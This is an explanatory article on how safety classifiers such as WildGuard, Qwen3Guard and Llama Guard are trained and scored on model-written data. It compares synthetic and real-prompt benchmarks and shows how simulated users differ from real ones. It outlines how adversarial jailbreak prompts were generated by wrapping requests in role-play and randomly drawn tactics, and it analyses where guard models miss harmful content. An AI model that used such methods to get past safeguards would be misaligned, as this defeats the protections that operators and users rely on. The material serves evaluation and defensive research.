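# Safety classifiers trained and tested on model-generated data: how far their reported accuracy can be trusted

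## How is a safety classifier built and scored with text written by a language model?

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt to an AI system, or the system's reply, as harmful or harmless under a written policy. It runs as a separate layer, and the surrounding software usually blocks flagged items or sends them for review. Many safety classifiers are now guard models, which are built on a language model and run beside a chatbot or agent. Meta's Llama Guard established this design in 2023. Well-known successors include WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

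Guards differ in their inputs and outputs. WildGuard takes a prompt and a reply and outputs three labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply refuses it, and whether the reply is harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard with a middle label, "controversial", for content that some applications would allow and others would not. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a small open guard that classifies only the prompt, before the chatbot answers.

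All of these classifiers learn from labelled examples, and many of the examples are synthetic data, meaning prompts, replies or labels written by a language model (the generator) rather than collected from people. Developers often produce the test set in the same way. A classifier can then score well because it has learned how the generator writes. In that case, its score would give little idea of how it handles real traffic (what users send to a deployed system and what the system answers).

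Developers use synthetic data for practical reasons. Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025), in *Backprompting*, point out that a team has no labelled production data before its product launches. Few companies have large logs of real traffic, and those that do don't share them. Privacy makes the shortage worse in fields such as health and finance. Logs are also an inefficient source of policy violations, because the vast majority of what passes through a deployed system violates no policy.

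Test examples are even scarcer for new policies. In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) wanted guards that each enforce a single company rule, such as one forbidding a customer service agent to disclose employees' GPS coordinates. The public benchmark they started from had 22 test dialogues for that rule, and it would have none for a rule that a company wrote last week.

### WildGuardMix, step by step

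WildGuardMix is the dataset used to train and test the safety classifier WildGuard. Newer collections are much larger, but *WILDGUARD* (Han, Rao and colleagues, 2024) documents nearly every step of how the dataset was made, and developers still report scores on its test set.

Han and colleagues began with four broad categories of harm (privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses), divided them into 13 subcategories, and listed narrower topics by hand within each, such as body shaming. They then gave GPT-4 a topic and the definition of its subcategory, and asked for three specific requests that a real user might plausibly send and that a language model should refuse. A program removed prompts whose wording overlapped too much.

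A classifier trained only on harmful prompts could learn to flag any mention of a weapon or a drug, so GPT-4 also wrote harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. One asks how best to "fire away with questions" in a debate, and another asks for Captain Ahab's social security number. Other harmless prompts discuss sensitive topics legitimately.

Han and colleagues next generated adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, which wrap a request in role-play or some other pretext to get past a model's refusals. They used a framework called WildTeaming, which takes its tactics from real conversations. OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic filter, picked out possibly harmful messages from two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. GPT-4 then separated the user's goal in each message from the tactics used to pursue it. For each adversarial prompt, the pipeline drew between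 two and seven tactics at random and had a model use them to rewrite one of the direct prompts. Harmless prompts were rewritten the same way, so that role-play would not be a sure sign of harm.

To get replies, Han and colleagues sent the synthetic prompts to eight language models, with an added sentence telling the model either to comply or to refuse. This gave them pairs of replies to the same prompt, one complying and one refusing. Many of the refusals were therefore written on instruction, and may not read like those a model produces without being told to refuse. An early version of the classifier had trouble with replies that help the user but add a warning, so GPT-4 wrote more of those. Finally, GPT-4 labelled the replies from the open models and recategorised items that had not come out as intended. Human annotators checked a sample of 500 items and mostly agreed with its labels.

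The finished training set has 86,759 items, each a prompt alone or a prompt with a reply.

| Source of the prompts | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, adversarial | 40,356 | 47% |
| Synthetic, direct | 35,024 | 40% |
| Written by annotators for earlier datasets | 9,491 | 11% |
| Real users | 1,888 | 2% |

Models produced an even larger share of the labels than of the text. GPT-4 labelled the prompts written by annotators, and the Moderation API labelled those from real users, so hardly any training label comes directly from a person. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may not match natural human input. They included the real users' prompts for that reason, but concede that there are too few to cover everything users do.

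Humans had a larger role in building the test set, WildGuardTest. It started as 1,725 prompt-reply pairs, all from the synthetic part of the collection rather than the real or annotator-written prompts. Three annotators judged each pair on all three questions. The researchers kept the majority label and dropped items on which no two annotators agreed. They then ran GPT-4 over the set and rechecked every item where its label differed from the annotators' label. The resulting set has human labels on machine-written text, and about 46 percent of its prompts are harmful.

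### Recall, precision and the other scores

The usual scores all come from counting four kinds of outcome. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 open guards on 79,331 texts. For the version of Qwen3Guard with four billion parameters the outcomes, as percentages of all texts, were these:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 46.0 | 8.8 |
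| Harmless | 20.9 | 24.4 |

Recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, is 46.0 / (46.0 + 8.8), or 84 percent. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags, is 20.9 / (20.9 + 24.4), or 46 percent. Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 46.0 / (46.0 + 20.9), or 69 percent. F1, the score that guard developers quote most, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.76 here.

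F1 does not count harmless texts that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged, so this guard could score a respectable 0.76 even though it flagged 46 percent of the harmless texts. The 46 percent is itself uncertain, because every harmless text in this benchmark came from one collection and was labeled harmless if an automatic toxicity score was 0.5 or lower. Some of the "false positives" are presumably toxic texts that scored just under the cutoff.

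Some benchmarks contain only harmful items. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts, all harmful, and so are the 239 HarmBench prompts that Han and colleagues used. On such a set, any classifier that flags at least one item has 100 percent precision, and one that flags every item has a perfect F1 score. The averages reported for Qwen3Guard and HaloGuard include both sets.

Scores also depend on the label policy, the written rules for what counts as harmful. Harsh and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts as harmful. When they counted them as harmless, recall on the same texts fell from 84 to 47 percent and precision rose from 69 to 89 percent. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of items that are harmful, which was 55 percent in this benchmark and is far lower in most real traffic.

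AUC, the last of the common scores, is the chance that a random harmful item gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Calculating it requires graded scores, but many guard models output only a verdict. Praharaj and Kasundra (2025), in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, recovered scores from the probabilities that Llama Guard 3 gives to its possible outputs. On one set of texts, the AUC was 0.777 when they used the probability of the label at the point where the model printed it, and 0.906 when they added up the label's probability over many possible outputs. A guard model's AUC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how its developers obtained the scores.

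### Validity

A score measures how a classifier performed on a test set, but readers generally want to know something else, such as how it will perform in their product. A score's validity is whether it supports the claim that people make from it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts this idea from psychological and educational testing, and treats validity as a property of how someone interprets or uses a score. On this view, a WildGuardTest score may support one claim but not another, so the test is not valid or invalid in itself.

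They write such an argument as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured scores M(F) of a set of models F, together with some assumptions A, imply an inference I. The most modest inference is from the test items to new items of the same kind. It holds if the test data are independent of the model, are sampled independently from one fixed distribution, and are numerous enough. The average error on the test then approximates the expected error on further samples from that distribution.

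WildGuardTest comes reasonably close to meeting these conditions for WildGuard, but the distribution it samples is the pipeline's output. The score supports a claim about further prompts that GPT-4 would write to the same instructions and that WildTeaming would rewrite with the same tactics. A claim about deployment also assumes that real prompts resemble the synthetic ones in the features the classifier relies on, and that the operator's label policy agrees with the one the annotators followed. A test set without real prompts cannot confirm either assumption. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses the term predictive validity for whether a score predicts performance in real deployment.

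Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the intended claim, listing the conditions it needs, collecting evidence for and against them, and then narrowing the claim to what the evidence supports. This method can be applied to a result from Han and colleagues, who report that using WildGuard as a filter around a chat model cut the success rate of jailbreak attacks from 79.8 to 2.4 percent. The attacks came from WildJailbreak, a collection from the same work as WildTeaming, the framework that produced WildGuard's adversarial training prompts. The result therefore supports the narrower claim that WildGuard stops most jailbreaks of the kind WildTeaming generates. It doesn't show how well the filter would work against attackers who use different methods.

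Benchmarks outside safety have the same problem. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) examines a benchmark for AI agents that analyse scientific data. A correct answer should show that the agent used the data, but when the researchers removed the data, the agents often kept their original answers and the benchmark still awarded 77 percent of its credit.

### Training, testing and labelling

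Synthetic data can be used as a classifier's training text, test text or labels, and any one of these can be flawed even when the others are sound.

Poor training text is the easiest of these failures to detect, as long as the test is independent. Cheng and colleagues built a detector for health advice in chatbot replies. They had Llama 3.1 write a question for each passage in some existing datasets and then answer it, and they trained the detector on the answers. They scored the detector on a separate benchmark, so any errors it learned from those answers could have lowered its score.

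A poor test can misjudge even a good classifier, and the error can't be seen from the score alone. Praharaj and Kasundra needed test texts that matched Llama Guard's categories and found no public set, so they had language models with their refusals disabled write texts that each broke two or three of the rules. They did not train the guards on these texts. They caution that such texts may lack the complexity and ambiguity of real harmful content.

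Labels can be wrong even when people wrote the text. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a training set drawn from existing datasets. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 added a category and an explanation to each item, and GPT-4o-mini discarded the incoherent ones. If a labelling model mislabels a certain kind of request, the classifier will learn the same error. If that model also labels the test set, the error counts as a correct answer. When a generator labels its own text, the text may also not match its intended label. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), from researchers at Apple, recommends treating all such labels as weak until someone has cleaned them.

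Some projects use language models to write training text, label it and write test data. Mazza and Levi trained their safety classifiers only on synthetic text, with labels that a panel of models decided by debate, and produced part of their test data by a similar procedure. Unlike many developers, they had a person verify every synthetic test item and also tested each classifier on a human-curated set.

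Guard models released in 2025 and 2026 are commonly trained on text written by language models. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls such data "a standard alternative to human annotation" and lists the data behind seven earlier systems. It lists WildGuard's data as collected, but WildGuard's own figures contradict this. With that entry corrected, the original Llama Guard is the only system listed without text that a model wrote or translated. Qwen3Guard trained on 1.19 million samples, some human-annotated and some synthetic. HaloGuard's corpus has 1.26 million records, which its developers generated from a written policy with 2,940 subcategories. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents a guard for AI agents, used 74 open-source models as generators.

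Developers also use existing datasets to build new ones. HaloGuard's developers used 49,550 prompts from WildGuard's data as style examples for their generator, and WildGuardTest is one of the seven benchmarks in HaloGuard's headline average. They kept the test items out of training, but the test set is still related to the prompts that helped shape the training data.

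## How do scores on synthetic tests compare with scores on real user prompts?

Han and colleagues tested WildGuard in 2024 on their own synthetic test set and on several public ones. For detecting harmful prompts, its F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100, as in the rest of this section) was 88.9 on WildGuardTest. On ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts to an open chatbot, it was 70.8. On a set of 1,680 texts that OpenAI released in 2022, it was 72.1. They ran other classifiers on the same sets:

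| Classifier | WildGuardTest | ToxicChat | OpenAI's 2022 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 88.9 | 70.8 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 87.9 | 68.3 | 70.5 |
| Llama Guard | 56.0 | 61.6 | 75.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 12.1 | 25.4 | 79.0 |

Training on synthetic data may not explain WildGuard's 18-point gap. GPT-4 has a slightly larger gap and never trained on WildGuard's data, although it did write much of the test text. Llama Guard and the Moderation API scored higher on the real prompts than on the synthetic ones, but the Moderation API did well only on the set that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy.

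WildGuard doesn't always score lower on human-written text. It scored 89.4 on the Aegis test set, whose 359 prompts come from people trying to provoke a chatbot. WildGuard's training data included about 3,100 prompts from the Aegis training set, which probably helped.

### ToxicChat

Developers of safety classifiers use ToxicChat more than any other benchmark of real user prompts, so how it was built matters for nearly every comparison below. For *TOXICCHAT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled what people typed into the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, between March 30 and April 12, 2023. They kept only the first message of each conversation and removed noise, personal details and the few messages not in English.

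Four of the researchers labelled the messages themselves, using an existing definition of undesired content. On a trial set of 720 messages, they agreed 96 percent of the time and found 7.2 percent of the messages toxic. To avoid spending most of their time reading harmless messages, they ran everything through Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, and counted any message scoring below about 0.04 as non-toxic without reading it. On the trial data, this shortcut would have missed one toxic message in 48. Two annotators read each of the remaining messages and settled their disagreements by discussion. The researchers then used GPT-4 to look for toxic messages the annotators had missed.

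The finished dataset has 10,166 messages, half for training and half for testing. According to the team's announcement, *ToxicChat* (2023), people labelled 5,634 of them, so about 45 percent of the labels come from the automatic filter. Roughly 7 percent of the messages are toxic, and just under 2 percent are jailbreaks. Some of the toxic messages are polite, such as one that asks for a ranking of races by IQ and ends with "Thanks!"

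The moderation tools of the time missed most of the toxic prompts. OpenAI's filter caught 11.7 percent, and Perspective caught 2.7 percent at its recommended threshold. Lin and colleagues suspected that these tools had been trained mainly on social media, where people state their views directly, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions.

The ToxicChat paper trained the same small language model, RoBERTa, on different datasets, five times each, and scored every version on ToxicChat's test half. Training on ToxicChat's own training half gave an F1 of 72.1. ToxiGen, a collection of statements that GPT-3 wrote about minority groups, gave 30.5. Jigsaw, a collection of comments that people wrote online, gave only 28.4. The best outside source was ConvAbuse, a collection of people's abusive conversations with chatbots, which gave 51.6, although its five runs varied widely (a standard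 deviation of 8 points). In this experiment, whether the training text came from people talking to a chatbot seems to have mattered more than whether people wrote it.

ToxicChat is also a narrow sample of real traffic. Its prompts came from people who tried a research demo in spring 2023, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that users of ChatGPT and other large services may differ. It has almost no prompts in languages other than English and none from later in a conversation.

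### Label policy and the share of harmful prompts

WildGuardTest and ToxicChat differ in what they count as harmful, as well as in who wrote the prompts. For WildGuardTest, Han and colleagues told annotators to mark a prompt as harmful if it sought misinformation, copyrighted text or private data, among other things. Lin and colleagues looked for toxicity in ToxicChat. A polite request for the full text of a recent novel would probably be labelled harmful in WildGuardTest but not in ToxicChat.

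Harmful prompts also make up a larger share of WildGuardTest (46 percent) than of the 2,853 human-labelled ToxicChat prompts that Han and colleagues used (13 percent). A smaller share of harmful prompts lowers precision, and therefore F1, even if the classifier is just as accurate on harmful prompts and on harmless ones.

Han and colleagues report only F1, so WildGuard's own gap can't be split into these parts. A newer guard trained on the same data gives a better view. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, built a guard called LR-GUARD and published its full error rates for one training run:

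| LR-GUARD trained on WildGuardMix | WildGuardTest | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| False-positive rate | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| Precision | 91.7% | 56.6% |
| F1 | 89.1 | 69.6 |

This guard caught a larger share of the harmful prompts in ToxicChat than in WildGuardTest, and flagged a smaller share of the harmless ones. Its F1 on ToxicChat was still 19 points lower, because only about 7 percent of the ToxicChat prompts in this test were toxic. If ToxicChat had the same proportion of harmful prompts as WildGuardTest, and the guard's recall and false-positive rate on it were unchanged, its F1 would have been about 92.

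A fall in F1 from the high 80s to around 70 is therefore weak evidence that a classifier handles real prompts worse than synthetic ones. WildGuard may also have been less accurate on the real prompts, but we can't tell from the two F1 scores.

### Removing the real prompts from training

It is more informative to keep the test fixed and change the training data. Han and colleagues did this in an ablation, a series of experiments in which they retrained WildGuard with one source of data left out each time. These are the F1 scores for harmful prompts:

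| Training data | WildGuardTest | ToxicChat | OpenAI's 2022 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 88.9 | 70.8 | 72.1 |
| Without real users' prompts | 88.7 | 60.5 | 69.8 |
| Without synthetic direct prompts | 89.8 | 75.3 | 73.5 |
| Without synthetic adversarial prompts | 84.4 | 71.1 | 75.3 |
| Without annotator-written prompts | 86.8 | 71.5 | 71.1 |

Training without the 1,888 prompts from real users, 2 percent of the training set, lowered the classifier's score by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, which consists of real user prompts, but by only 0.2 points on the synthetic WildGuardTest. A developer who had only the synthetic test would have concluded that these prompts made no difference and might have dropped them. ToxicChat's labels and share of toxic prompts stayed the same, so neither can explain the drop.

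Training on the 1,888 prompts may have helped WildGuard more on ToxicChat than on user prompts in general. Some of them came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Lin and colleagues cite as a source of more conversations from the Vicuna demo, the website where ToxicChat's prompts were collected. Leaving the 1,888 prompts out of training lowered WildGuard's score on OpenAI's 2022 set by only 2.3 points.

The synthetic direct prompts, by contrast, seem to have made WildGuard somewhat worse on ToxicChat. They made up 40 percent of the training data, yet WildGuard scored 4.5 points higher on ToxicChat when trained without them, and slightly higher on WildGuardTest too. Han and colleagues conclude that each source of training data is essential, and the direct prompts clearly helped on some other tests. Without them, F1 on the HarmBench prompts fell from 98.9 to 79.3.

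Han and colleagues give one score for each version, with no repeated runs or error bars, but two other results give a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. Han and colleagues also trained WildGuard from six different base models, and the scores ranged from 70.8 to 73.8 on ToxicChat and from 88.2 to 89.5 on WildGuardTest. Islam and colleagues trained LR-GUARD on WildGuard's data with three random seeds and found standard deviations of about 1 point on ToxicChat and 0.2 on WildGuardTest. The loss of 10.3 points is far larger than either kind of variation. The gain of 4.5 points is less certain, and the change of 0.2 on WildGuardTest is too small to distinguish from chance.

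### Guard models from 2025 and 2026

Newer guards have mostly matched WildGuard on WildGuardTest without far exceeding it, but their ToxicChat scores vary much more. The table combines results from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* with the comparison that Islam and colleagues compiled, which includes GuardReasoner, CoLaGuard and LatentGuard, three guards from other teams.

| Guard | WildGuardTest | ToxicChat | Trained on ToxicChat's training part? |
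|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode | 88.9 | 68.9 | Datasets not named |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose mode | 85.6 | 82.8 | Datasets not named |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 89.0 | 74.8 | Yes |
| CoLaGuard-8B | 89.4 | 75.3 | Yes |
| LatentGuard-8B | 88.3 | 81.2 | Yes |
| LR-GUARD, trained on WildGuardMix | 88.9 | 69.3 | No |
| LR-GUARD, trained on ToxicChat | 73.8 | 83.7 | Yes |

The two Qwen3Guard rows come from the same model. In strict mode its "controversial" verdicts count as harmful, and in loose mode they count as harmless. This choice alone changes the ToxicChat score by 14 points and shrinks the gap between the two tests from 20 points to less than 3. Qwen's developers attribute this to ToxicChat's more permissive labels. This comparison is the clearest sign that label policy can produce a gap as large as WildGuard's with no change in the prompts or the model.

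Qwen3Guard's headline average of 90.0 on English prompts uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark, so it combines the strict score on WildGuardTest with the loose score on ToxicChat. An operator who doesn't know in advance which policy fits a given message has to pick one mode for all messages, and the average doesn't measure how well either mode does alone.

GuardReasoner, CoLaGuard and LatentGuard trained on a mixture that included ToxicChat, WildGuardMix and Aegis data. Their ToxicChat scores measure how well they classify more messages from a source in their training data, which is easier than classifying messages from a new product's users.

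Islam and colleagues trained separate versions of LR-GUARD on WildGuardMix, ToxicChat and Aegis 2.0, all from the same base model, and averaged each version's scores over three seeds. Each version did best on the test from its own source. On ToxicChat, the version trained on ToxicChat scored 14 points higher than the one trained on WildGuardMix.

The advantage of training on ToxicChat came from fewer false positives. In the run with full error rates, the version trained on ToxicChat flagged 1.4 percent of the harmless prompts, and the version trained on WildGuardMix flagged 5.3 percent. The WildGuardMix version caught more of the toxic prompts (91 percent against 85), but in a live product, where nearly all messages are harmless, it would wrongly block almost four times as many messages as the ToxicChat version.

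But training on real prompts did not make a better classifier overall. The version trained on ToxicChat missed 37 percent of the harmful prompts in WildGuardTest, compared with 13 percent for the version trained on WildGuardMix. This is not surprising, because ToxicChat's training half has only about 5,000 prompts and few jailbreaks. The version trained on Aegis 2.0 scored 82.9 on WildGuardTest and 70.4 on ToxicChat.

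F1 can also hide a rise in false positives, which users would notice far more than a change of a few points in F1. On the Aegis 2.0 test set, the version trained on WildGuardMix had a respectable F1 of 82 but flagged 40 percent of the harmless prompts, more than six times its rate on WildGuardTest.

Some other guards have smaller gaps. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports 86.8 on WildGuardTest and 79.1 on ToxicChat for its own model. In Qwen's tests, Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored lower on both, at 73.0 and 51.3.

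Scores for the same guard can also differ between reports. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a competing guard, reports an F1 of 58 for Qwen3Guard-8B on ToxicChat, 11 points below even the strict score that Qwen reported. The paper used each model's published prompt and settings. The gap may be partly due to the choice of test items, since some teams use only the prompts that people labelled and others use the whole test set. A difference of a few points between two guards therefore means little if the scores come from different reports.

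Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, avoided this problem in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (June 2026) by running every guard itself on the same 7,232 prompts. Of these, 5,083 came from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest, and 450 from XSTest, a hand-written set that includes many harmless prompts with alarming words. NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards, was a partner in the project, but Artificial Analysis describes the analysis as independent.

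Some guards, such as ShieldGemma, need a policy at run time. Artificial Analysis wrote one broad policy for each of these guards and used it on all three datasets. If a dataset's labels follow a different policy, the guard loses points for applying the one it was given.

Artificial Analysis's headline score is the average of the three F1 scores. Equal weights keep the large ToxicChat set from dominating, but two thirds of the score then comes from prompts that no user sent to a chatbot. A 15-point drop on ToxicChat would lower the average by only 5 points. Artificial Analysis also charts recall against the share of harmless prompts that each guard allows, with a chart for each dataset. Those charts are more useful than the average for choosing a guard.

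### OpenAI's internal test

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results on one private test and two public ones for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that label text according to a written policy they are given. OpenAI compared the pair with Safety Reasoner, a model it uses internally for the same job, and with some general-purpose models.

In the internal test, each model received several policies at once and got credit for a text only if it labeled the text correctly under every policy.

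| Model | Internal test, all labels right | OpenAI's 2022 set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The scores in the first column are lower than those in the other two, but they use a stricter measure, which requires a model to be right about every policy for a text. If each text came with four policies and a model was right about each one 82 percent of the time, with independent errors, it would get all four right for only 45 percent of the texts. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, the size of the internal set or the origin of its texts, so we can't tell from the results how much harder the texts themselves were.

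The best and worst models are 20 points apart on the internal test but only 4 or 5 points apart on the public sets. Safety Reasoner beats gpt-oss-safeguard-120b by 6 points on the internal test and by 2 on ToxicChat, and the two are level on the 2022 set. Someone comparing these two models on public scores alone would have little reason to prefer either.

The strict scoring explains part of this, because it magnifies small differences in accuracy. The internal test may also favor models that OpenAI trained to apply written policies. But applying several policies at once is close to what a moderation team needs, and neither public set tests it.

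OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A company with that much data may therefore get more accurate results from a trained classifier than from a model that reads the policy.

### Publicly reported failures

For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and the news. They kept 68 real, harmful chatbot conversations for which credible sources had published enough of the text, including one from 2016 in which Microsoft's chatbot Tay denies the Holocaust. To measure false positives, they had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in all 68 to make them harmless, then edited the results by hand. The harmless half of the dataset is therefore partly synthetic.

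They ran ten moderation systems on these conversations, along with three general-purpose language models. The table shows a selection.

| System | Harmful conversations caught (of 68) | Harmless conversations flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 8 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 12 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
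| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 61 | 5 |

(*RealHarm* lists LLM Guard's false-positive rate as 40 percent, but that figure is the share of its flags that were wrong. It flagged 35 of the 68 harmless conversations, or 51 percent.)

Most of the dedicated systems caught no more than half of the failures. Label policy probably accounts for much of this. Misinformation was the most common problem, making up more than a third of the incidents, and a filter can't recognise a false claim without access to the facts. In other cases the chatbot lost track of the conversation or made a promise its owner had not authorised. Filters for toxic or dangerous content have no rules against these failures. Claude and GPT-4o did much better, but Le Jeune and colleagues had listed RealHarm's ten categories of failure in the models' instructions.

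The conversations are also far from a random sample of traffic. Each one got past whatever safeguards the product had, and someone then thought it worth publicising. The percentages are imprecise because there are so few cases. Llama Guard's 43 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 31 to 55 percent. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against using RealHarm as a quantitative benchmark.

A review of real incidents is useful for finding failures that a synthetic test might leave out. In one reviewed incident, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information about a discount. WildGuardTest's pipeline would be unlikely to produce this case because it starts from harmful topics, while the customer had asked an ordinary question and the harm came from the answer.

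## How do synthetic prompts differ from what people actually type?

Several differences between WildGuardTest and ToxicChat affect scores at once, and some notation helps to separate them. Let x be a text and y its correct label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. A test set or a product's traffic has a distribution p(x, y), the probability of drawing text x with label y. It factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

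A distribution shift is a difference in p(x, y) between the data used to train or test a classifier and the data it receives in use. There are three basic kinds.

Suppose every request for help with card fraud in a test set is a complete, correctly spelled sentence, while users type "how do ppl clone cards". Both get the same label under the policy, but the classifier has been tested only on the first kind. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the probability of a label given an input, p(y | x), does not.

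In a base-rate shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. For example, harmful prompts might look the same as before but make up 7 percent of the data instead of 46. An ambiguous prompt is then less likely to be harmful. If a phrase is ten times as common in harmful prompts as in harmless ones, a prompt containing it is harmful with probability 0.89 at the higher base rate and 0.43 at the lower one.

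The labeling rule shifts when a change in label policy changes p(y | x), the probability of label y given prompt x. The same request for an explicit love scene may be harmful under a homework helper's policy and harmless under a fiction-writing site's policy.

Moving from a synthetic test to a real product usually involves all three changes. Only the change in p(x) can be measured without labels, and most of the research below measures it. Much of that research uses ordinary, harmless conversations, so it provides more evidence about harmless prompts, p(x | y = 0), than about how people phrase harmful requests.

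### Length, spelling and pacing

The most detailed comparisons come from work on user simulators, which are language models that play the user so that developers can test a chatbot without recruiting people. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, took 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and had a model summarise what each user was trying to do. Seven simulators then attempted the same tasks. Some received only an instruction to act as a human user, while others also received a persona suited to the task. Only one of the seven, UserLM, was trained on real users' messages.

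| User | Turns | Words per conversation | Words per turn | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 7.0 | 150 | 21 | 9.2 |
| UserLM | 7.4 | 90 | 12 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.0 | 418 | 60 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.3 | 309 | 72 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.0 | 659 | 131 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.2 with persona | 7.0 | 2,102 | 300 | 6.5 |

The prompted models wrote three to fourteen times as much per turn as real people did. The number of turns is less informative, because Liu and colleagues kept only real conversations with at least four turns and limited the simulated ones to between four and ten. UserLM's messages were short partly because its settings capped them at 25 words.

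The error rate comes from an automatic grammar checker. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 made less than a quarter as many errors as real people, but GPT-5.2 with the plain instruction came close to the human rate. So synthetic text isn't always cleanly spelled, though a model with a similar error rate may not make the same mistakes as people. *TRACER* (2026) found that typos, fillers and unfinished utterances were common in real customer service chats and often missing from simulated ones.

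Harmful prompts in public test sets vary in length depending on how they were made. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports an average of 18 tokens (words or pieces of words) for direct requests in HarmBench and 142 for WildJailbreak's model-rewritten adversarial prompts. A test that mixes such sources may have a realistic average prompt length but contain few prompts of the lengths that users send.

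Simulated users also reveal information faster. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) paired 998 real WildChat messages with a model's reconstruction of the same message. A language model judged the real message to be more like a user's in 63 percent of pairs and the reconstruction in 12 percent, with ties in the rest. The largest difference was in the pacing of information.

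*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 airline and retail tasks and found the same pattern. Simulators often gave a name, email address, order number and date in one message, whereas a customer would typically ask for help with a return and give a first name. Only 1 percent of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29 percent of people's. GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its turns, and people were polite in 15 percent of theirs.

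The difference in length doesn't appear in every study. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) used the retail tasks from the same benchmark and found that simulated and human users took a similar number of turns and wrote a similar number of words per turn. It did find the difference in politeness. Markers such as "please" or "thank you" appeared in 39 percent of simulated turns and 20 percent of human turns.

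Simulators also vary less from one conversation to the next. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which introduced UserLM, the variance in the number of turns was 2.8 for UserLM and below 1 for the prompted GPT simulators.

These habits made the simulated users easier to serve. The customer-service agent that Zhou and colleagues tested completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators. The people were paid to play customers, so real customers may differ even more from the simulators. In a small trial on 50 tasks, a simulator that was told about the differences moved closer to people in some habits, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

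How a user spreads a request over several messages may affect a safety classifier more than how politely the user words it. If a user reveals a harmful aim over several short messages, each message may look unlike the self-contained requests in most synthetic sets. Neither WildGuardTest nor ToxicChat tests this.

### Vocabulary, topics and language

A model that writes a prompt often knows things that the user would not. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, looked for this in web searches. They used 100 topics, each with a short backstory of why someone is searching. Crowd workers who had seen only the backstory had already written roughly 108 queries per topic. Eight language models then wrote 77,004 queries for the same topics.

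In one backstory, a friend is worried about their health after visiting Britain during the mad cow disease outbreak. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". One model's query instead mentioned NHS guidance, prion disease and variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob, terms the searcher would more likely learn from the results.

Ma and colleagues counted a term as answer-side if it was prominent in the relevant documents but absent from the backstory and from every worker's query. Such terms made up 7.4 percent of the models' non-generic concepts and appeared in 97 of the 100 topics. The 7.4 percent average includes two conditions in which the researchers showed the models material from relevant documents. With a plain prompt, the share was 6.8 percent, and a third of the queries contained at least one answer-side term. Instructing the models to avoid unsupported terms reduced the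 proportion of queries containing an answer-side term to a fifth.

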